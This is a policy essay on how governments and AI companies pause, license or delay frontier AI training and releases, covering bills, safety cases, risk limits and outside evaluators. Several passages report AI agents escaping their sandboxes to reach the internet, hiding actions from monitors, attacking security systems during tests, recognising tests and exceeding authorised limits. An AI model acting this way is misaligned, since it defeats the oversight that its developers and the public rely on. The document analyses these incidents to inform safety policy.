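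On July 20, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had cut off internal access to a model built for very long tasks. Limited use inside the company had revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face with much broader measures, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume as it met new security rules. The response also included the two-week halt to reinforcement learning.

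Part of the reason was Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI suspected could break into well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed work on Astra on August 7. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28 once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day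 pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic initially stopped a narrower range of work. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later postponed pretraining its next model so that it could improve alignment and the security of the model's weights.

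| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to October 1 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed August 31 |
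| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

A lot of work continued during these pauses. In August, for example, OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs, other research and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company says the new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not estimated how much later its next models will arrive.

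The September pause produced the best evidence that stopping was useful. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The result also reflects badly on the August pause, which was mainly meant to secure those same systems. OpenAI had decided its safeguards were good enough to restart its largest run, but it had to stop again 23 days later.

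### What an outsider could check

Almost everything the public knows about these pauses comes from the companies. OpenAI disclosed the length of the August halt but not its dates or how much compute the halted work normally used. According to tbreak, Gina Neff, who runs a technology policy centre at the University of Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release".

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*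 (2026).

Anthropic's delay is even harder to check because no outsider saw the original date. One piece of supporting evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to a new base model. Tech Trenches notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but also that Anthropic first presented the delay to investors as a business risk and, five weeks later, to the public as leadership on safety.

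An embedded evaluator could confirm the day the run began, but a run postponed for safety looks the same as one waiting for chips or data. To make a delay checkable, a company would have to give an outsider its training schedule in advance and record the reason for every change. This would take little effort, and the company wouldn't have to publish the schedule. The evaluator would also need to see what the company did with the chips in the meantime. A six-week postponement could delay the finished model's abilities by much less than six weeks if researchers spent the time on experiments that improved the postponed run.

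A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Amodei still promises to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely, but thezvi found no explanation of why he expects to recognise when that is the case and then stop.

### Orders to stop

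Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the government to be able to order a shutdown, and introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3.

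The sponsors' text covers AI systems that were developed using computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

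If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, he or she could order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to obey, preserve the model weights and records, and warn its users where practicable. Officials would check compliance through audits, data from the system or a visit. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

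Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Anthropic spent more than twice that, about $49 million a day, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a company close to an important result might decide to pay. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and a court's ruling would be harder to ignore.

Lieu's best argument for the bill draws on the export control that forced two Anthropic models offline in June. He calls this an improvised use of a blunt trade instrument, with no option between doing nothing and a shutdown affecting users around the world. His bill would have the department consider intermediate steps, such as slowing a system down, giving it less compute, disabling one dangerous ability or returning users to an earlier version.

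However, the bill would do little to pace development, because it doesn't mention training and an order can only follow an incident. It might not even have covered the attack that prompted it. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the lawyer would still have to show that OpenAI counts as an operator of a model it doesn't offer to anyone. The department could try to fix this by using its power to update the definitions.

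Some types of incident are defined much more precisely than others. One requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from behaviour that nobody intended. Another, a "loss-of-control scenario", requires no damage, only that a system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could cover a coding agent that ignores an instruction and publishes a file. The requirement that orders be proportionate would prevent most absurd results, but officials would still have wide discretion.

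Two other proposals would let the government act before harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress became public in October. Tech Trenches reports that under that draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

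| Proposal | Who decides | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has already happened |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured |

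Anthropic's draft is the most precise and gives companies the most protection from arbitrary decisions by officials, but its standard is hard to meet. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of it, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen. The FRONTIER Act's test is easier to meet and is the only one of the three that refers to development, but two Commerce Secretaries could interpret "imminent" very differently.

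### Permission before training continues

All three proposals let a company continue until officials show a reason to stop it. Under a permit, the company can't continue until it shows that doing so is safe. The usual document for this is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about applying them to frontier AI is recent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea from deployment to development, including training.

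OpenAI moved towards this position in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that the duty to align and control models covers training, evaluation and deployment. It called for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and said developers should be willing to slow down when protections are insufficient. A rule based on this position would require a company to present a safety case before it could continue frontier training. OpenAI applied a version of this rule to itself when it held back its largest run, though it also judged the evidence itself.

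A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not lead to an attack on outside systems", and divides it into smaller, testable claims. These could follow OpenAI's three safeguards. Alignment makes the model unlikely to attempt an attack, monitoring should catch an attempt, and isolation should stop an attempt that the monitors miss. Suppose the model attempts an attack in one task out of 100, the monitors miss one attempt in 20, and isolation fails one time in 50. If these failures are independent, an attack succeeds once in 100,000 tasks. But a model clever enough to fool the monitors may also be good at escaping. If it always escaped when the monitors missed it, an attack would succeed once in 2,000 tasks, 50 times as often.

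The evidence for each step also has limits. OpenAI built a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is an impressive improvement. But even if a model behaves well in 300 tests in a row, testers can be only 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 1% of similar tests. At a rate of 1%, a company that gave it 10,000 such tasks would see about 100 attempts. Astra can also recognise many tests, which makes its perfect score even less reassuring.

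A permit law would also have to specify what happens when the regulator doesn't answer an application by the deadline. If the application is then refused by default, a shortage of staff at the regulator could halt the whole industry. If it is approved by default, companies could submit thousands of pages and wait for the deadline to pass.

### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project proposes a numerical standard for safety cases. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a limit. The assessments have to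 cover future risk because nobody could correct the rule after a takeover.

In the group's example, three frontier companies would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The assessors put the chance of a takeover at 75% without the rule and around 40% with it. The group calculates that a 40% total risk allows each company a risk of roughly 1% a month.

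The arithmetic is right. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one ends in a takeover is:

1 − 0.99^54 = 41.9%

But the calculation uses 18 months, the time the transition would take at full speed, and the rule is supposed to slow companies down. If they stayed at the limit for longer, the total risk would rise.

| Companies at 1% a month | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 36 months |
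|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 42% | 66% |
| 5 | 60% | 84% |

To keep the total risk at 40% over 36 months, the government would have to set a monthly limit of about 0.47% for each of three companies. A monthly limit doesn't fix the total, which also depends on how many companies take part and how long the dangerous period lasts. To control the total, a government would need to set a risk budget for the whole period and divide it up. The group expects the risk to vary, with safer months early on, so the highest monthly limit would be above the 1% average.

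These risks are enormous by other industries' standards. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high, and the harm would be much worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks reducing the risk even to 1% a month may be extremely difficult. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to the data centre. The assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

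A risk limit has the advantage of slowing only what is dangerous. If a safer design needs ten times as much computation, a company gains nothing by choosing it under a limit on research compute, but under a risk limit that design might let the company continue while a competitor had to stop. Companies would also have a reason to pay for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the cost of the model use it covers. If staff caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, they could lower the assessed risk by withdrawing that model, whereas a general slowdown would leave it in use.

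### Who decides that the risk is 1%

Nobody knows how to measure the risk, so the limit is less precise than it looks. The AI Futures Project notes that a METR risk report contains no numerical estimates. Experience would also be slow to correct bad estimates. If three companies each carried a true risk of 1% a month, they would have a 70% chance of getting through a year without a takeover, compared with 96% if the risk were 0.1%. A year without a takeover is therefore weak evidence that an assessor who said 0.1% was right.

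The choice of assessors could matter more than the evidence. Suppose three equally weighted assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company has to stop. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with one who says 1%, the average falls to 0.6% and the company can continue, even though its models haven't changed. With billions of dollars at stake, companies would put pressure on whoever appointed the assessors.

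It is also unclear which event the assessors should predict. The AI Futures Project mentions the point when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, and the point when a billion people are dead. The government may have lost the power to intervene long before the second. The first is more useful, but the group admits it is still somewhat vague and may be harder to agree on.

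Although the group prefers a well-run risk limit to its other proposals, it says a risk limit is easier to abuse than a compute rule. An official who dislikes a company can't use a uniform compute limit to punish it alone. A company could still bribe an inspector to ignore forbidden computing, but investigators would have a definite fact to check, which is whether the chips did that work. However, an assessor who raised a risk estimate from 0.8% to 1.2% could always call it an honest judgment. The group also worries that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game, and that companies would reduce their risk for the coming month while neglecting safety research that takes years.

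As safeguards, the government could assign assessors at random and publish their estimates with reasons. It could also ask them to predict events more common than an AI takeover, such as how many agents will escape their test environments next month, and give more weight to assessors who predict well. This would expose careless assessors, although someone who is good at predicting small security failures might still be wrong about a takeover.

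A simpler rule would replace the probability with a list of events that automatically stop work. OpenAI already has a similar internal procedure. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. A law could require a similar stop whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, and let training resume only after an outside evaluator had confirmed the repair. Under such a law, OpenAI would have needed that confirmation before October 1.

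Such a rule would be much easier to enforce than a 1% limit, but it would miss any danger that came without warning and give companies a reason not to look for breaches. The list would also have to distinguish serious events from minor ones. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a rule that paused training after every such incident could have kept the company from training models for much of the year.

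## Control over when models are released

A release rule applies after training, when a company wants to offer a finished model to customers. Officials can check compliance more easily than they can check a safety case, because a release happens in public on a known date. In June 2026 the US government held back or shut off the best models of two companies, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

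### From notice to withdrawal

The mildest release rule requires a company to notify an agency of what it is about to release, or to publish its safety tests, before going ahead. Under compulsory testing, the company must also hand over the model and wait for the results, usually until a deadline. If an official or a court can block the release, the model can stay off the market even after the tests are finished. In a staged release, a small group of customers gets the model before everyone else, often so that they can protect important computer systems. In a withdrawal, the government orders a company to restrict or switch off a model that people already use.

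All of these rules need a definition of release that covers a "limited preview" sold to 10,000 businesses but not a model shown to ten partners. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would require a system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) only when a company offers a model for "general access". A company could perhaps avoid this duty for months by calling its product a preview.

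### What the US government did in June

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, for the first time under President Trump.

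The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much weaker. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so it can't delay a release if the company refuses to take part.

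Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the government's export powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials had discovered that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days before. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It relaunched Fable 5 in early July.

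Next, in late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman wrote to employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration approved a general release after more testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, about two weeks after the partners got it.

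OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's best models, so a request from the same administration was hard to turn down. Within a month of an order that ruled out preclearance, American companies were in practice asking for permission to release models. This supports critics who call pacing too vague, because the government published no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet. DW reported that OpenAI itself wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases".

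### The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. The plan would require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, once the agency had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

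This could delay a release by more than a day, but the blueprint doesn't say how long the deadline should be or when compulsory testing would begin. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She thinks this would work for most risks but would be weakest against catastrophes, because neither publishing a warning nor suing the company afterwards would undo one. OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation, yet its plan leaves each company to decide when to release its own models.

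Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, goes further. An agency could act in four situations:

- The company has not completed and published the required reports or outside evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

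The agency could then fine the company or forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court, but could take temporary measures in an emergency. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. An overly lenient evaluator could then leave the agency unable to act, so Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random in important cases.

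Anthropic's framework is less strict than the essay published with it. In that essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aeroplanes and says that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The framework presents this blocking power as one of several "possible approaches" and sets no waiting time before release. Outside evaluators would review risk reports that companies publish every six months. A company that had met its reporting requirements could therefore release a new model between two reports, and the public might use it for months before an evaluator reviewed a full report on it. An aircraft maker, by contrast, needs a certificate before it can sell a new design.

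The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a complete federal framework to replace state rules on the same risks. Anthropic accepts this only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the matters that law covers. Khan warns that Congress might override the state laws before CAISI has working tests. Overriding them would have little immediate effect on release dates, because they can hardly delay a release, but states would lose the chance to pass stricter laws.

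### Bills that would require approval

By December, members of Congress had proposed stronger powers than either company had. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

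Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

They consider the draft SAFE AI Act stronger still. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", so the bill would regulate pace directly. The bill leaves those bounds to be worked out later, and setting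 them would require an agreed scale of capability, which would have all the same problems as indices and perplexity.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, regular testing might not start until July 2028. The bill may not become law. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but they would still need many Republican votes to override a veto.

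### Rules in Europe and the states

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. If the company disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the rules don't require approval or an automatic waiting period before release, and the Commission would normally have to gather evidence before it could block a model.

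California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. In the report, the company has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can release the model as soon as the report is ready. The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1 million per violation. New York's legislature first passed a version of its RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, dropped that ban and is much closer to California's law. Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside auditors, but they don't approve individual releases.

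In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Can it delay a release by a day? |
|---|---|---|
| White House order | In force, but voluntary | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Yes, until CAISI finishes or misses its deadline |
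| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Yes, but only after one of the four listed violations |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Yes, for up to 60 days, or longer if the company ignores the NSA's recommendations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, until the company has approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Yes, if the model fails federal standards |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, but only if the Commission intervenes |
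| California, New York and Illinois | Passed | Only while the company finishes its documents |

### Models that companies held back

Companies delayed or limited several releases in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after saying it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

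| Model | Date | Who restricted it | Reason | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Anthropic | It could find software flaws on a large scale | Selected partners |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 | US government | Risk of foreign misuse, after a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | No customers, until Fable 5 returned in early July |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June to July 9 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Hacking ability | A small group of partners |
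| GPT-6 Astra | From September | OpenAI | "Critical" hacking ability | The public, without advanced hacking help |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI | It exceeded its authorised limits in tests | No customers |

These cases show that leading companies can hold back a model and survive, at least for a few weeks or months. Keeping Mythos Preview from most customers reduced the risk because the danger lay mainly in what customers might do with it. The danger from GPT-6.1 Astra came from the model's own behaviour, so keeping it from customers protected them but not OpenAI's research systems, where other agents had already escaped their restrictions.

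### Progress inside the company

The main objection to using release rules to slow AI is still that development continues inside the company. A short delay may also matter little. The government's request delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks, but the chief executive of one software company said he had been testing the model "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). OpenAI's staff had presumably had it for at least as long.

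The same delay also leaves the public further behind as research speeds up. Suppose a company finishes a more capable model every 40 days and each one waits 60 days for review. The review alone then puts the public one and a half generations behind the company's researchers. If the company speeds up to one model every 20 days, the gap grows to three generations. The review hasn't slowed development, but voters and legislators now judge AI by models much less capable than the ones they ought to worry about. METR's discovery of three unreleased Anthropic models suggests that this gap was already large in October.

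Supporters reply that a law can cover internal deployment too. Several texts do this, but most only require information and don't stop a company from using the model in the meantime. Anthropic's framework would have companies include any substantially riskier internal models in their six-monthly risk reports. OpenAI wants outside assessors to check "highly capable internal deployments" periodically. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

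Only the SAFE AI Act would require government tests before internal deployment, so it would control development as well as release. It would have to define carefully when internal deployment begins, because researchers routinely try unfinished versions during training. If every version needed a test, training might almost stop. A regulator could instead require the test before a company lets a model run as an agent on its research systems, or before more than a small team can use the model. Both events leave records that an inspector can check.

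The June export order showed that the government can already interfere with a developer's internal use of its models, though only crudely. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). An American researcher could apparently have kept using Mythos 5 to develop its successor while a foreign colleague could not. Restricting access by nationality makes some sense as protection against spying, but very little as a limit on AI self-improvement.

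### What defenders can do with the time

Release delays are easier to defend as a way to prepare for a new model than as a way to slow AI down. If a bank gets a new model a month before criminals do, it can use the model to find its own weaknesses. The June order set up a clearinghouse in which companies and officials share the software flaws they find and decide which to repair first.

A month's delay before release may be too short. Suppose a new model can find 3,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and engineers can fix 200 a week. They would fix about 860, or 29%, in 30 days and need 15 weeks to fix them all. The delay would still be useful if they began with the most dangerous flaws. But users also have to install the repairs, and a rural hospital may take much longer to do so than a large bank.

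Biological defences take longer still. Anthropic's framework recommends systems that detect new outbreaks early and stockpiles of protective equipment, which it notes take years to build. A 60-day review is too short for that and can only give testers a chance to find out whether a model's safeguards are good enough to release it before those defences exist.

Staged release also gives power to whoever chooses the first customers. A company could favour its biggest clients, and an administration could favour its political allies. A bank that gets a new model two months before its competitors gains a commercial advantage unrelated to security. A fair rule would specify in advance which kinds of organisation qualify for early access, such as power companies and developers of widely used software, and would require publication of the list of those chosen unless secrecy was necessary.

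### Models that anyone can download

When officials became worried about Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off because the model ran on computers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the model or passed it on. Withdrawal orders, including those in the AI Kill Switch Act, therefore do little about open-weight models, and any control has to come before release.

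Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't fit these models well because it relies on developers to report incidents, and a developer can't see what people do with copies they run on their own machines. Anthropic's framework covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, so a smaller developer could publish the weights of a powerful model without taking on any of the framework's duties.

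Testers would also have to judge open-weight models by a stricter standard, so a model that passes as a hosted service might fail as a download. A company that runs its own model can add filters that block dangerous requests and fix them when someone finds a way around. Users who download a model can remove the filters, and with some further training they can often remove the model's tendency to refuse. A proper test would therefore measure what the model can do after someone has tried hard to remove its safeguards.

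A developer could still publish weights in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four versions of increasing size between February and November because it was worried about misuse. A developer today could sell access to a model for six months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. This would delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but six months without a serious problem while filters were in place wouldn't show what people could do with the filters removed.

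A US power to block releases could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, so some proposals restrict the use of such models instead. OpenAI proposes banning from federal devices any frontier system that has not had a recognised safety evaluation, and a bill by Gottheimer would ban Chinese open-weight models from those devices. These bans might protect government computers, but they would not affect how widely the models spread.

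### Too few testers

A testing deadline works only if there are enough people to meet it. Suppose five companies each release a new covered model every two months, which requires 30 evaluations a year. If one team needs 30 days for each model, it can complete about 12 a year, and two teams can complete about 24. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the other six models would reach the public without a finished test. If the law instead made companies wait, the queue would grow by six models a year. Three teams would be enough on average, but releases come in clusters. For example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public within days of each other in July.

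Khan thinks the main constraints are hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay much more, and building secure systems for classified tests. Khan considers money for computing a lesser constraint, since running tests takes far less compute than training a model. A draft House bill from June implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two days. Gottheimer says private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

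The deadline in OpenAI's blueprint makes this worse, because testing would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Companies could also exploit the rule by releasing their riskiest models when they knew the agency was overloaded. Khan suggests a limited extension as an alternative to automatic permission, and the American AI Security Act includes one. But a 30-day extension helps only if the agency can catch up in that time.

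Congress could charge companies a fee for each evaluation and use the money to hire testers, much as drug companies' fees help pay for reviews at the Food and Drug Administration. The budget would then grow with the number of models. Congress could also allow a staged release if testers missed their deadline, with the model going only to a limited group of customers until the test was complete. The company would earn some revenue while it waited, and the public would not get an untested model just because the testers were late.

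## Inspectors, legal powers and agreements between companies

Testers who arrive shortly before a release see only one finished model. To check a waiting period, a compute split or a pause, an inspector needs to know what a company does with its chips and models the rest of the time. Several methods could help, but each leaves gaps.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training dates, internal use of models, test results | Anything the company keeps off limits or a small team has no time to read |
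| Whistleblowers | Deliberate evasion and attempts to hide it | Breaches that employees don't notice or are afraid to report |
| Compute records | How many chips ran, for how long and for which team | Work with a false label, and chips missing from the records |
| Devices on network cables | Whether chips are exchanging data as they do in a large training run | Whether an agent is serving a customer or doing research |
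| Signed reports from chips | Which software a particular chip ran | What other chips did |

### METR's access at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. A month later, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

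Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

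These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It also reports that some experts question the reviewers' independence because the companies choose them.

METR's October study of AI research at Anthropic is the best public example of what an outsider can learn this way. It doesn't test the new arrangement directly, because it began earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the study was separate from the commitment on embedded evaluators. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. It did so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check,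 but defended them as the right decision.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, which is a good sign of METR's independence. But METR's study also shows how little even a well-placed inspector can say about the speed of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

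If a law had forbidden Anthropic to improve its models more than 1.5 times as fast as before, METR could not have told a court with much confidence whether the company had broken it. An inspector with the access METR had could find out when each model finished training and who used it the next day. This is a strong reason to prefer rules based on dates and chips to the "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" in the draft SAFE AI Act.

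The number of inspectors is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get teams of examiners. Six people are too few for a general audit, but they could probably check whether a lab observed a waiting period, because they would need only a few kinds of record.

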